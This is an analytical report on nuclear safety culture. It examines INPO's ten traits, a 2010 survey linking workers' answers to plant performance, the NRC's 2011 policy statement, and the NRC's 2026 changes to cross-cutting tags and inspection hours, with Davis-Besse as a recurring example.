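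The plant's workplace accident record, among the best in the American nuclear industry, was no better a guide. Preventing falls and burns takes discipline, but it does not require anyone to ask where the rust in a filter comes from. A survey asking whether employees were afraid to raise concerns might also have produced good results, judging by what most of them said in 2003. GAO did find weaknesses in how the plant handled concerns. In one case, a worker had to repair an air conditioner without a respirator although he was worried about inhaling boric acid. But mostly, people at the plant reported problems and their managers failed to resolve them.

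Comparing the leak rate with the plant's own history, instead of with the legal limit, would have given a warning by 1999. So would asking how long the company had been postponing improvements because of cost, or checking a few completed work orders against the equipment itself. These signs are easier to pick out now than they were then, because leakage estimates fluctuate from day to day and can even be negative, and a plant typically writes several hundred problem reports a month. Judging how useful such warnings are would also require counting the plants that showed the same signs but had nothing wrong with their reactor heads.

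In October 2003 NRC officials discussed possible indicators of safety culture with the agency's advisory committee, including how often a problem recurs at a plant and how quickly the staff correct it. An indicator of recurring problems that counted only what the plant recorded as problems could have missed the 28 cleanings of the same air coolers, because FirstEnergy had turned the cleaning into routine maintenance.

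## INPO's ten traits and whether they track plant performance

After the corrosion at Davis-Besse, the American nuclear industry tried to write down what a good safety culture looks like. An industry advisory group drew up eight principles, which INPO published in 2004. In 2012 INPO replaced them with ten "traits", using terms it had worked out with the NRC's staff. The traits give an assessor far more to look for than INSAG's 1991 definition did. It is less certain that plants with more of these qualities also run more safely. The main evidence is a 2010 survey of American plant workers, which found real but modest correlations.

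### From eight principles to ten traits

Under the 2004 principles, everyone at a plant is responsible for nuclear safety, leaders show their commitment to it, people trust one another, and decisions put safety first. Staff are also expected to treat nuclear technology as special, question what they see, learn from experience and constantly examine safety. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture Addendum I* (2009) translated these principles into specific conduct for executives, managers, supervisors and workers. For example, executives should consider a candidate's safety record when choosing leaders, and supervisors should ask before a job, "What is the most likely undesired consequence of this action?" INPO warned plants not to use the addendum as a checklist.

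INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) defines a trait as a pattern of thinking, feeling and behaving that emphasises safety over competing priorities. INPO sorted the ten traits into three groups modelled loosely on INSAG's 1991 report. The table paraphrases one attribute of each trait and describes behaviour that would suggest the trait is present or absent.

| Group | Trait | One attribute | Sign of presence | Sign of absence |
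|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual commitment | Personal accountability | People feel responsible for doing their own job safely | A mechanic raises a worry at the briefing before a job | Everyone assumes that somebody else has reported the leak |
| Individual commitment | Questioning attitude | People stop when they are unsure | An operator investigates an odd reading before going on | The operator blames the gauge and carries on |
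| Individual commitment | Safety communication | Leaders explain their decisions | A manager tells the crew why a job has moved | The crew finds out from the new schedule |
| Management commitment | Leadership accountability | Leaders spend time where the work is done | A manager watches a job and discusses it with the crew | Managers know the job only from reports |
| Management commitment | Decision-making | People choose the prudent option over the merely permitted one | A supervisor shuts down a reactor whose condition is uncertain | The supervisor keeps it running because it has not exceeded a limit |
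| Management commitment | Respectful work environment | People welcome differing opinions | A junior engineer disputes a manager's assumption and gets a proper answer | People keep their objections until the manager has left |
| Management systems | Continuous learning | The plant learns from events elsewhere | Engineers change a procedure after a fault at another plant | Staff file the report without asking whether it applies to them |
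| Management systems | Problem identification and resolution | The plant fixes problems as fast as their importance requires | Staff go back to check that a repair worked | The same fault keeps returning |
| Management systems | Environment for raising concerns | Workers have a channel outside line management | Workers use the channel and get answers | Workers say they would be afraid to use it |
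| Management systems | Work processes | The plant keeps equipment within its design margins | Planners keep the maintenance backlog short | Planners postpone the same job again and again |

Most of the older principles are still recognisable in the table, but two are now only attributes of other traits. The special nature of nuclear technology comes under questioning attitude, and constant examination under leadership accountability. Communication, work processes, the handling of problems and the freedom to raise concerns had no principle of their own in 2004, although INPO touched on some of them under trust and learning. The new list therefore gives more weight to systems that an assessor can check in a plant's records.

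INPO also changed its definition of safety culture. The old definition described values and behaviours that leaders model and members absorb, and that make nuclear safety the overriding priority. The new one describes a "collective commitment by leaders and individuals" to emphasise safety over competing goals, which gives workers a more active part. It is also less absolute about safety's priority, because INPO wanted wording to suit every industry that uses nuclear technology. INPO added that nuclear safety remains the overriding priority for power plants.

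INPO's document avoids the logical problems with INSAG's definition. INPO places each plant on a continuum and advises leaders to watch how the culture is changing rather than look for an absolute value. It defines safety culture by values and behaviour, not by its result, so researchers can test whether a better culture leads to greater safety.

The traits matter most when safety conflicts with production or cost control, as it does when a repair would delay a restart. INPO describes the three goals as "quite complementary," and over many years they may well be, since a reliable plant saves money and has fewer emergencies.

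### One vocabulary for the industry and its regulator

By 2011 American plants had to work with two sets of terms for safety culture. INPO and the companies used principles and attributes, while NRC inspectors used components and aspects. INPO might criticize a manager under one heading and the NRC under another, and staff were confused about what a healthy culture required.

The industry asked the NRC to help develop a shared set of terms. The NRC first finished its June 2011 policy statement, which listed nine traits for everyone it regulates, from power plants to parts suppliers. It then held four public workshops between December 2011 and January 2013. *Safety Culture Common Language*, which the NRC published in March 2014, describes the work. At the first workshop, a panel from the NRC, INPO and the industry's lobby group gathered the various safety culture terms and sorted them by theme.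 They used the NRC's nine traits as the main themes and added a tenth, decision-making, which they considered equally important for nuclear organisations. At later workshops they divided the ten traits into 40 attributes and wrote examples for each.

INPO's ten traits are the NRC's nine plus decision-making, with slight differences in two of the names. INPO has "leadership accountability" where the NRC has "leadership safety values and actions", and it leaves out the word "effective" before "safety communication". The NRC's staff and the industry agreed on the wording of the traits, but it has no legal force, and the NRC published it for information only.

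WANO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (May 2013) spread the list beyond the United States. It adopted the ten traits and their attributes, with only small changes in wording, for reactors of every type. WANO had issued its own version of the older principles in 2006. The IAEA followed with a Harmonised Safety Culture Model in 2020.

A shared vocabulary makes it easier to compare evaluations and to pass lessons from one plant to another, but it doesn't make the evaluations independent. INPO and the NRC both overlooked the corrosion at Davis-Besse, and two assessors who use the same list may be more likely to miss the same problems. The list is also limited by how the panel wrote it. Its members had long experience of nuclear plants, but they sorted existing terms by meaning and did not compare plants that had accidents with plants that had none to find out which qualities made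 the difference.

### How the traits break down

Each trait has a set of attributes, and each attribute comes with examples of the behavior it describes. Leadership has eight attributes, more than any other trait, and the environment for raising concerns has only two. Altogether, the NRC lists more than 200 examples.

The trait "questioning attitude", for instance, has four attributes. One is "challenge the unknown", which means that people stop when conditions are uncertain and deal with the risk before they continue. For example, they investigate a surprising test result instead of explaining it away or automatically assuming that an instrument is faulty. An assessor can look for this behavior in a logbook or during a simulated emergency, which would be hard to do with only the phrase "questioning attitude" as a guide.

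Inferring traits from examples is less reliable. An operator investigating one strange reading does not prove that the plant has a questioning attitude, since the operator may be unusually careful or may have known that someone was watching. Neither INPO nor the NRC specifies how many examples establish an attribute, or how many attributes establish a trait. Many examples also use words such as "appropriate", "timely" and "thorough", so two assessors can watch the same meeting and disagree about whether it met the standard.

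### A postponed repair

Suppose a plant is due to restart on Friday after refuelling. On Wednesday an engineer reports that a bearing in one of the emergency cooling pumps vibrates more than it did at the last test, though still within limits. Replacing the bearing would delay the restart by three days and cost the company almost $3 million in sales, at $40 per megawatt-hour. The plant manager puts off the repair until the next refuelling, 18 months away.

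The manager may be right. The bearing might easily last another 18 months, and opening up a working pump carries risks of its own. To judge the culture behind the decision, an assessor would have to find out how the manager reached it. At least seven of the ten traits are relevant:

- Leadership accountability: The NRC expects senior managers to ensure a rigorous evaluation of the safety implications of deferred work. The assessor would need that evaluation and its date, because an analysis from the following week may only justify a decision the manager had already made. The terms of the manager's bonus would also be useful.
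- Decision-making: People should have to show that it is safe to go ahead, and nobody should have to prove that it is unsafe. Minutes of the meeting might record which side had to make its case.
- Problem identification and resolution: Staff should extend a due date only through a process that considers safety, and should take precautions in the meantime. The corrective action program would show whether they had, for example, arranged to measure the vibration every week.
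- Work processes: The plant should have few postponed maintenance jobs. The assessor would count them and check how many times planners had already postponed this one.
- Questioning attitude: Someone should have asked why the vibration was rising and whether the other pumps had the same bearing.
- Safety communication: Managers should have told the staff the reasons for the delay. The assessor could ask several mechanics separately what those reasons were.
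- Respectful work environment: The engineer should have been able to object. Only a private interview is likely to reveal whether the engineer wanted to, and what happened to the last person who did.

NRC guidance recommends combining observation, interviews and focus groups, and looking for consistent attitudes and behaviour. In this case, the most useful evidence would probably come from other repairs. If the plant faced 20 similar choices in the past five years and never delayed a restart, managers have probably been putting the schedule first. If it delayed four restarts and can explain why those four faults were more serious, the decision to postpone this repair looks considered. The pump's later performance would add little, because a bearing that lasts 18 months may have been sound or the manager may have been lucky.

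The example also shows how much the traits overlap. An assessor could record this one decision as a weakness in seven traits, and readers of the assessment might think the plant had seven separate problems. The overlap also makes the traits harder to test statistically.

### The survey of 2010

INPO surveyed workers at nearly every American nuclear plant in the summer of 2010. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared their answers with records of the plants' performance. Morrow and Barnes worked for the NRC and Koves for INPO, which owned the survey data. A review for the NRC's advisory committee had argued in 2002 that research on safety culture could not progress until someone established a link between it and safe operation.

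INPO picked about 100 people at random from each plant, including long-term contractors. It invited 6,333 people and received 2,876 usable responses, an average of 46 from each of 63 sites. Those sites made up 97 per cent of the country's operating plants. Respondents used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate their agreement with 110 statements, such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals".

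The survey came two years before the ten traits. Its statements were drawn from the 2004 principles, IAEA and NRC material, earlier research and the views of industry experts. Morrow and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which groups questions people tend to answer alike, on a random half of the responses and found nine factors: management commitment, willingness to raise concerns, decision-making, supervisors' responsibility for safety, questioning attitude, communication, personal responsibility, the priority of safety, and training quality. They cut the number of statements to 60 and checked the grouping on the other half.

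These nine factors differ from the NRC's nine traits. Two INPO traits, work processes and problem identification and resolution, have no factor of their own. The labels can also mislead. For example, a sample statement under "questioning attitude" is that personnel promptly identify and report conditions that can affect nuclear safety, which INPO would now put under problem identification. The study therefore tests the traits only indirectly, through the ideas behind them.

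Morrow and colleagues compared each plant's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and −1 means that one falls at a constant rate as the other rises. Lower values are better on all 11 measures, so the researchers expected negative correlations, of about −0.2 to −0.3. The figures below are for the overall safety culture score. An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than once in 20 tries.

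| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams | −0.37\* | −0.27\* |
| Safety allegations that workers took to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36\* |
| Inspection findings with a cross-cutting cause | −0.39\* | −0.20 |
| Those findings that concerned human performance | −0.28\* | −0.12 |
| Those findings that concerned identifying and fixing problems | −0.37\* | −0.27\* |
| Lasting cross-cutting problems declared by the NRC | −0.23 | −0.26\* |
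| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30\* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27\* | −0.45\* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36\* | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31\* |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Plants with better scores tended to perform better. The overall score correlated significantly with six performance measures in 2010 and seven in 2011, but only scrams, chemical impurities and findings about fixing problems were significant in both years. Taken separately, the nine factors had 198 correlations with the performance measures, of which 84 were significant, all in the expected direction. About ten would be significant by chance, although the tests are not independent.

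The survey scores and the scrams of 2010 had about 14 per cent of their variation in common (the square of their correlation), so most of the difference between plants was associated with something else. If both measures followed a bell curve, a plant in the lower half of the survey would have about a 62 per cent chance of being in the worse half for scrams, compared with 50 per cent if the measures were unrelated. A low score may justify looking more closely at a plant, but is weak evidence for any conclusion about it.

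The effect is similar in size to those found in other industries. Morrow and colleagues report that earlier reviews, which pooled many studies, found correlations of −0.22 to −0.39 between safety culture and accidents or injuries. Correlations with employees' own reports of safe behaviour were higher, from 0.43 to 0.61, which is not surprising, since the same people supplied both sets of answers.

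Workplace accidents were the only measure with no significant link to the overall score in either year. At Davis-Besse, too, the workplace accident record had been a poor indicator of nuclear safety.

### Which parts of the survey mattered

Decision-making and questioning attitude were most often related to performance, with 15 and 14 significant correlations out of a possible 22. Plants where workers reported less of a questioning attitude had more allegations to the NRC in both years. Morrow and colleagues suggest that these workers may be less confident that the plant will deal with a problem internally.

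Personal responsibility had only four significant correlations. Its average score was 6.54 out of 7, because nearly everybody agreed with statements such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". When almost all workers give the same answer, it cannot distinguish a good plant from a bad one. Personal accountability comes first in INPO's list of traits, but asking workers about their own seems to be a poor way to measure it.

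These differences between factors call for caution because plants that scored well on one factor usually scored well on most others. The score for management commitment had a correlation of 0.98 with the score for the whole survey. The researchers tried to separate the factors by putting all nine into one equation for each measure. Together, the factors accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in allegations in 2010 and 48 per cent in 2011, but an equation with nine factors and only 63 plants will fit partly by chance. After a standard correction for this, the share of variation explained for scrams in 2010 dropped from 24 per cent to 12. Some results were also the opposite of what would be expected. With the other factors held constant, plants where workers said that safety had priority received more allegations. This probably reflects the difficulty of separating such similar answers.

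The survey also assumes that a plant has a culture its workers share. Workers at the same plant agreed more than chance would explain, but the published figures imply that only about 6 per cent of the variation in individual answers was between plants, with the rest between people at the same plant. Averaging the answers of 46 people gives a fairly stable score for the plant, but it hides those differences, some of which follow rank. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture*, a report on surveys at nuclear sites, found that managers almost always had a more positive view than the people doing the work. The consultants at Davis-Besse in 2003 considered such a gap unusual. If it is normal, an assessor should ask how large it is and whether it is growing.

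### Cause and effect

The correlations do not establish that a better culture makes a plant run better. INPO ran the survey once, and Morrow and colleagues say that a single survey does not allow conclusions about cause.

Poor performance may lower the scores. By the time workers answered the questions, between June and August, the plant had had about half of its scrams for the year. Someone who has just been through two emergency shutdowns and a critical inspection may well think less of the management. The correlations with 2011 look more convincing because the survey came first, but a plant with unreliable equipment in 2010 probably still had it in 2011, and the researchers did not adjust the later results for the earlier performance. Something else could also affect both scores and performance. For example, an owner short of money might cut maintenance and staff, which would cause breakdowns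 and make workers doubt that safety comes first.

Several of the performance measures also reflect opinions about the culture. When NRC inspectors attribute a finding to a cross-cutting cause, they are judging how people at the plant work, and workers may hear that judgement before they fill in a survey. The counts for human performance and for fixing problems add up to the total count of such findings, so these three rows of the table are not three separate confirmations. Scrams and chemical impurities are better tests because they depend much less on opinions of the staff.

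No reactor in the sample had a severe accident, so the study could not show whether the survey would help predict one. Scrams and impure water may be early signs of the kind of neglect that leads to disaster, but at Davis-Besse the figures the NRC rated gave no warning. INPO's older principles took this possibility into account. The *Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment Process Manual* (2009), a handbook from the same industry initiative, says a plant should recognise the pitfalls of focusing on a narrow set of performance indicators.

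### Later tests

Two later studies tried to relate safety culture to performance using other data. The first took place at the Hanford Site in Washington State, where a contractor looks after 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste in 177 underground tanks. Hammond, King and two colleagues surveyed the workforce in 2017 and 2020, using statements based on INPO's ten traits, and received 1,529 and 1,722 responses. King and Hammond (2023), in *Interpretive Guide to "Understanding the relationship between safety culture and safety performance"*, reprinted the study and explained it for safety staff without research training. They said its purpose was to "validate an accepted belief in the safety domain".

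The survey did not convincingly link INPO's ten traits to the company's performance. The answers did not distinguish the ten traits from one another, so the researchers merged them into four factors. They then compared these with 29 measures of performance, including injuries, contamination and overdue repairs. They found that 6 per cent of the correlations with monthly figures and 2 per cent of those with quarterly figures were significant. Chance alone would make about 5 per cent significant. The researchers highlighted one measure, missed medical appointments, that was related to the same factor in both years, but the company tracks it to control costs, not to measure safety.

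King, Hammond and their colleagues nevertheless concluded that their hypothesis had support, mainly because of further calculations that used all four factors at once. Some of these results ran opposite to the hypothesis. In 2020, for example, better leadership scores were associated with more unexpected equipment failures and similar events. The researchers suggested that visits by executives might distract workers, or that trust in leaders might make them complacent. Both are possible, but the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain. The 2017 calculations also fitted four factors and a constant to only seven quarters of data. A formula with five adjustable numbers can come close to matching almost any seven data points, and in one case the match was almost perfect.

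The Hanford study is weak evidence against the traits because it covered a single company with no operating reactor. Each survey also produced only one set of scores, and the researchers do not make clear how they matched these with as many as 29 monthly values of a single measure. Still, the study adds to doubts that workers' answers can distinguish ten separate traits.

In *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)*, Siegl, Clarke and colleagues met a similar difficulty with the IAEA's harmonised model, which they used as the starting point for a survey commissioned by Britain's nuclear regulator. They spread decision-making and continuous learning across several parts of their model, because individuals, managers and organisations all make decisions and learn. A mechanic, for example, can report whether a supervisor listens but can hardly judge how the board makes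 decisions. After two rounds of testing, they had 60 statements and six dimensions: senior leadership, line management, accountability, reporting, readiness to challenge, and how engaged and valued people feel.

The second round covered 3,480 people at 15 of Britain's 17 licensed nuclear companies. The six dimensions accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in how people rated their organisation's safety performance, and 17 per cent of the variation in how they rated their own. The first figure is more than twice the share of variation that any single correlation with the overall score in the American study would explain, but it relates two sets of opinions from the same people. Someone who likes working at a plant will tend to rate both its culture and its safety highly.

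Siegl and colleagues had hoped to use records of actual performance, but they found no measure that would allow a fair comparison between reactors, waste stores, defence sites and a plant still under construction, so they asked the regulator's inspectors for ratings instead. Comparable records exist for American reactors, so a stronger test is possible. INPO could give the same survey every year and see whether a fall in a plant's score comes before a rise in its scrams, after allowing for how many scrams it already had. In 2014, Morrow and colleagues called for repeated surveys of this kind.

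## The US regulator's policy statement and its use in inspections

INPO's ten traits grew out of nine that the NRC published in June 2011, in a policy statement addressed to everyone it regulates. The statement sets out the NRC's expectations rather than legal requirements, so no company can violate it. Separately, NRC inspectors have since 2006 recorded which habits they think contributed to the faults they find, and a plant that shows the same weakness often enough gets extra attention. In 2026 the NRC made those records less detailed and cut its routine inspection hours by more than a third.

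### A policy for reactors and hospitals

The NRC's five commissioners had issued narrower policies after trouble at particular plants. The NRC's page *Safety Culture Policy Statement* lists a 1989 policy on the conduct of plant operations, which followed the Peach Bottom shutdown, and a 1996 policy on workers' freedom to raise concerns. In 2008 the commissioners asked their staff to expand the agency's safety culture policy to cover security as well as safety, and to suit every holder of an NRC licence or certificate.

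The NRC also licenses medical users of radioactive material, so the new policy had to suit hospitals as well as power plants. In February 2010 the agency held a three-day workshop to find common ground. According to the NRC's record, participants proposed well over a hundred marks of a good safety culture. People from power plants wanted good briefings before a job, while medical staff wanted patients to get the right drug in the right dose and to understand the risks. One participant wrote of handling radioactive material, "I cannot be a 'wild cowboy'", and another promised to get enough sleep before work.

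The workshop sorted these suggestions into eight traits and produced a definition, which the commissioners later adopted word for word. The definition is the source of INPO's 2012 wording about a collective commitment to safety, and it adds that the purpose is to protect people and the environment.

The traits changed more than the definition did. At the workshop, a questioning attitude was one of the suggestions listed under the reporting of problems. The final policy made it a separate trait, bringing the total to nine. INPO's later list of ten has the same nine traits plus decision-making. The policy describes each trait in a single sentence, and the one for a respectful work environment says only that trust and respect "permeate the organization".

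Security was one of the two reasons for starting the work, but the traits barely mention it. The workshop's trait on solving problems covered issues of "safety or security", while the final version mentions only safety. The policy does say that an organisation's culture should match both the safety and the security significance of its work.

The commissioners approved the policy on 7 March 2011, four days before the Fukushima accident, and it took effect when the NRC published it on 14 June.

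### What an expectation is worth

The policy covers licence holders, licence applicants and suppliers of safety-related parts. The NRC says they all "should take the necessary steps to promote a positive safety culture" by fostering the traits as they apply to their own organisation. It adds that its list of traits is incomplete and that some traits will matter more to one organisation than to another. When the commissioners approved the text, they told the staff to explain it to those it covers and to help them use it as they saw fit.

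David Lochbaum, who had criticised the NRC over Davis-Besse, thought this amounted to very little. In *NRC and Safety Culture*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum (2014) wrote that having none of the traits was "as acceptable to the NRC as having all NINE". He asked, in effect, why the agency did not require a positive culture if it was so important to public safety.

In 2004 the NRC had already argued to GAO that judgements about culture were subjective and that examining a company's organisation came close to managing it. The breadth of the 2011 policy made it even harder to write a rule. A regulation that suits a reactor with 800 employees may make no sense for a clinic with six, and the policy's list of traits is incomplete, so it cannot serve as a test of compliance. An inspector who cited a company for lacking trust and respect throughout the company would have to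 prove it, possibly before a judge.

Lochbaum's criticism of the policy statement is accurate, but it omits that parts of two traits are already required by law. Criterion XVI requires plants to find and correct faults, and NRC regulations forbid retaliation against workers who raise concerns. For the rest, the NRC could have taken a middle course between stating an expectation and making a rule that demands trust. It could have required every plant to commission an independent assessment of its culture at fixed intervals and publish the findings, without prescribing what they must be. The agency knew such a requirement was workable because it had imposed yearly outside assessments on Davis-Besse as a condition of restart.

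Lochbaum also questioned whether the NRC was fit to judge other organizations' safety culture. He had used a freedom of information request to obtain the report of a focus group at the agency's regional office in Texas, which met after a 2009 survey of NRC staff. Employees said their supervisors had confronted them after they went to a senior manager under the "open door" policy. One said of the formal procedure for dissent, "I'll never do it, it's a black mark if I am not successful". This was one group in one of four regions, and people with grievances may have been the most eager to talk. Still, the NRC relies on its inspectors to report unwelcome findings about plants, so a reluctance to speak up inside the agency weakens its oversight.

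### Cornerstones, colours and columns

The NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process in 2000 to move away from subjective judgements. Michael King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told the commissioners in a 2026 paper, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, that the process had replaced a grading system with a reputation for being inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque.

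The process divides a plant's performance into seven "cornerstones". Four concern the reactor: preventing the events that start accidents, keeping safety systems ready, keeping the barriers around the fuel intact, and preparing for emergencies. Two concern the radiation that workers and the public receive, and the last is physical security. Resident inspectors and visiting inspectors from the regional office carry out the same baseline program of inspections at every plant.

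When inspectors find a more than minor failing by the company, they record a finding and give it a colour. Green means very low safety significance, white low, yellow moderate and red high. Companies also report performance figures, such as the number of unplanned scrams, which also get colours. Results worse than green count in a table called the Action Matrix, whose five columns run from normal operation to unacceptable performance. The further right a plant moves, the more inspections and meetings it faces.

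Anyone can check why the regulator placed a plant in a particular column of its action matrix, which was a main aim of the process. But the process did not rate a company's attitude to safety, and Davis-Besse had kept its green ratings until 2002.

### Tagging the cause

In August 2004, after Davis-Besse, the commissioners told the staff to bring safety culture into the oversight process. By January 2006 a working group had drafted a list of 13 components of safety culture, including resources, work control and how a company manages changes to its organisation. The NRC's *Safety Culture Components for January 18, 2006 Public Meeting* (2006) explains that the group kept to matters that were unambiguous, within the agency's remit and visible to inspectors using their existing methods.

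Under the 2006 changes, an inspector who had written up a finding also considered its cause. The inspector could assign the finding to one of three areas: human performance, problem identification and resolution, or safety-conscious work environment. These are called cross-cutting areas because they affect all seven cornerstones. Within the area, the inspector then picked a narrower cause, called the cross-cutting aspect. For example, problem identification and resolution had separate aspects for identifying problems, evaluating them, resolving them and spotting trends.

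A tag of this kind is not a violation. It does not change the colour of the finding, and it does not count in the Action Matrix. It matters only when tags pile up. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the manual in force since May 2026, sets these thresholds for a "cross-cutting theme":

| Area | Findings needed for a theme | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Human performance | 20 | 12 months |
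| Problem identification and resolution | 12 | 12 months |
| Safety-conscious work environment | 1 | 18 months |

The third threshold is much lower, presumably because frightened workers stay silent, which keeps the number of findings low. The NRC can also declare a theme in that area on other grounds, such as proven retaliation.

The staff look for themes twice a year and report them to the company by letter. If a theme appears in three consecutive assessment letters, it becomes a "cross-cutting issue". The NRC then tells the company what it must do to close the issue, plans its own follow-up and may ask for an assessment of the plant's safety culture. Because each review looks back 12 months, one bad half-year can put a theme in two consecutive letters but not three. The process therefore identifies persistent weakness and is deliberately slow. For faster warning, the manual suggests that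 NRC managers talk to a company when findings in one area have been rising for more than a quarter, or when the resident inspectors are worried.

The yearly review of a plant is meant to take between 20 minutes and an hour. Staff must consider INPO's conclusions about the plant as a check on their own, but they do not mention INPO's conclusions in the public letter.

### The vote to drop aspects

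Two instructions from outside the agency led the NRC to reconsider the tags. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, as quoted in the NRC's response to Congress, legislators told the agency to look for more efficient ways to inspect and to assess, among other things, the cross-cutting issues program. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to remove unnecessary burdens from its oversight of reactors. The staff responded in June with a paper, SECY-25-0045, that recommended keeping the three areas and dropping the aspects.

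The commissioners split three to two on this point (Safford, *Commission Voting Record*, 2026). Ho Nieh, who became chairman while the paper was under consideration, was in favour. In *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045* (2025), he cited staff reviews from 2014 and 2020 that had found the program was not achieving its aims. Some aspects duplicated others, and inspectors and companies spent much effort arguing over how to label findings of little importance. Matthew Marzano also voted for the change. In *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*, he thought broader categories would make inspectors more objective and reveal cultural problems better. Douglas Weaver approved the whole paper.

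David Wright agreed that the program was too subjective but voted against the change. He wrote in his *Notation Vote Response Sheet* (2025) that the program was the only part of the oversight process that captured anything about safety culture, and he wanted the staff to look for objective ways to evaluate culture before changing the program. Bradley Crowell also voted against the change, writing in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045* that the program provided early signs of declining performance, which gave people time to act.

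Nieh warned against the search that Wright proposed. He wrote that the NRC has few people trained in behavioural science and that the effort was unnecessary without signs of trouble. He thought the agency could learn enough about culture from its resident inspectors, its follow-up inspections at plants with poor results, and industry organisations that watch culture more closely. The NRC would then rely partly on INPO, whose evaluations are not public.

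The commissioners decided on 26 January 2026 that inspectors would tag findings with an area only, as Safford's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records. The commissioners also asked the staff to reconsider the thresholds for a theme or find another objective way of declaring one, as Marzano had suggested. The change took effect with the new manual on 14 May, and the NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) shows that the staff removed aspects from the procedure for follow-up inspections at the same time.

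The NRC has not removed aspects from all of its procedures. The September 2026 version of its procedure for inspecting how plants handle problems still treats the absence of a theme in "identification" or "trending", which are both aspects, as a sign of a good program. Inspectors no longer assign aspects, so no plant can have such a theme.

### A generator that fails to start

Suppose an emergency diesel generator fails to start during a routine test because a fitting on its fuel line had come loose. Mechanics had reported the loose fitting eight months earlier. An engineer correctly judged that it needed replacing, but planners then postponed the job three times. The inspector concludes that the company violated Criterion XVI, which requires it to correct known faults promptly, and rates the finding green because a second generator was available.

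Before May 2026, the inspector could tag this finding with the area "problem identification and resolution" and, within that area, "resolution". Now the tag includes only the area. The table lists other possible causes of the same failure, with the old and new tags for each.

| What lay behind the loose fitting | Aspect before May 2026 | Tag since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics saw it and did not report it | Identification | Problem identification and resolution |
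| An engineer studied the report and chose the wrong cause | Evaluation | Problem identification and resolution |
| Planners kept postponing the repair | Resolution | Problem identification and resolution |
| Other generators had the same fault and nobody compared the reports | Trending | Problem identification and resolution |

These weaknesses need different remedies. If mechanics keep quiet, managers should find out whether they are afraid or think reporting is pointless. If planners keep postponing repairs, the plant may need more maintenance staff, or a manager who will accept a later restart. At Davis-Besse, staff mostly reported problems, but managers failed to resolve them. Unlike the area tag, separate tags for "identification" and "resolution" can show which step failed.

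The written report on the generator would still describe the three postponements, but the new system would not count the finding with others of the same kind. If a plant had nine findings about problem resolution in a year, eight of them for repairs that came too late, the eight identical tags would have stood out under the old system. The new system has a threshold of 12 findings for that area, so nothing would happen unless somebody read all nine reports and noticed what they had in common.

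Accepting this loss is defensible, because two inspectors could easily disagree about the generator. A planner who postpones a repair three times has arguably also failed to evaluate how urgent it was. If such disagreements are common, a count of eight "resolution" tags is less reliable than it looks, and the count by area is cruder but more reliable. The 2010 survey of plant workers also gives the areas some support, since its link was with findings across the whole area of fixing problems. Even so, the NRC could have merged the overlapping aspects and kept a few that inspectors can tell apart, such as whether anyone reported the problem.

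### The cut in inspection hours

In February 2026, King's paper, SECY-26-0014, set out what he called the most substantial change to the oversight process since it began. The staff proposed to cut baseline inspections by 38 per cent, measured in hours per site per year. That figure includes cuts the NRC had already made in 2025 and others it was proposing separately for security.

| Inspections | Before | Proposed |
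|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem resolution, performance figures and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The first row includes one small item that is a legacy of Davis-Besse, the review of boric acid corrosion. This review is part of the inspection of pipes, welds and other barriers, which the staff left largely unchanged because those barriers hold in radioactive material. But they recommended fewer hours for the boric acid review, citing survey data and the industry's good performance. Inspectors who review how a plant handles problems must still look back at least five years for some slow-moving faults, and the procedure lists boric acid accumulation as an example.

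The staff also wanted to abolish the team inspection of problem identification and resolution. Every two years, a team of four had visited each plant to judge whether its corrective action program worked. Under the proposal, resident inspectors would have assessed the program by following up a few selected problems a year, and the regional office would have sent a team only if it saw signs of trouble.

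The commissioners approved most of the paper on 25 March but rejected that part. Herrera's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the memorandum of their decision, keeps the team inspection in the baseline program. The inspection now takes place every three years, with two fewer people, and covers only the corrective action program. The other subjects teams used to examine, including whether anything at the plant discourages people from speaking up, have become optional yearly samples, according to a presentation by two NRC engineers (Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*). In September the NRC shortened the team's visit to one week and budgeted 64 to 81 hours for it, compared with 105 to 121 hours in the presentation.

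The commissioners then cut engineering inspections further than the staff had proposed, changing King's annual 175-hour inspection to one every three years. Obadina and Siwy calculate that this saves another 117 hours a year, while keeping the problem-resolution team adds back 35. If nothing else in the staff's figures changed, the annual total falls to about 1,163 hours, a cut of 42 per cent. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, a fact sheet from the same month, still gives 38 per cent.

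### A higher bar for findings

In the March decision, the commissioners also raised the threshold at which inspectors document a failing as a finding, which may affect the record of safety culture more than the loss of the aspects. In most cases, the failing must now have had some actual impact. A mistake that causes a scram counts, but one that might make the plant less stable in future is minor. A loss of safety margin is also minor as long as the equipment can still perform its function.

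The generator that failed its test would meet this threshold. Suppose instead that, a week before the test, an inspector notices the loose fitting and the three postponements while the generator still starts. The company's conduct is the same, but the failing may now count as minor, in which case it would produce no green finding and no tag. The company still has to fix the fitting. Inspectors may mention minor violations in their twice-yearly review of trends, but those violations do not count towards a theme.

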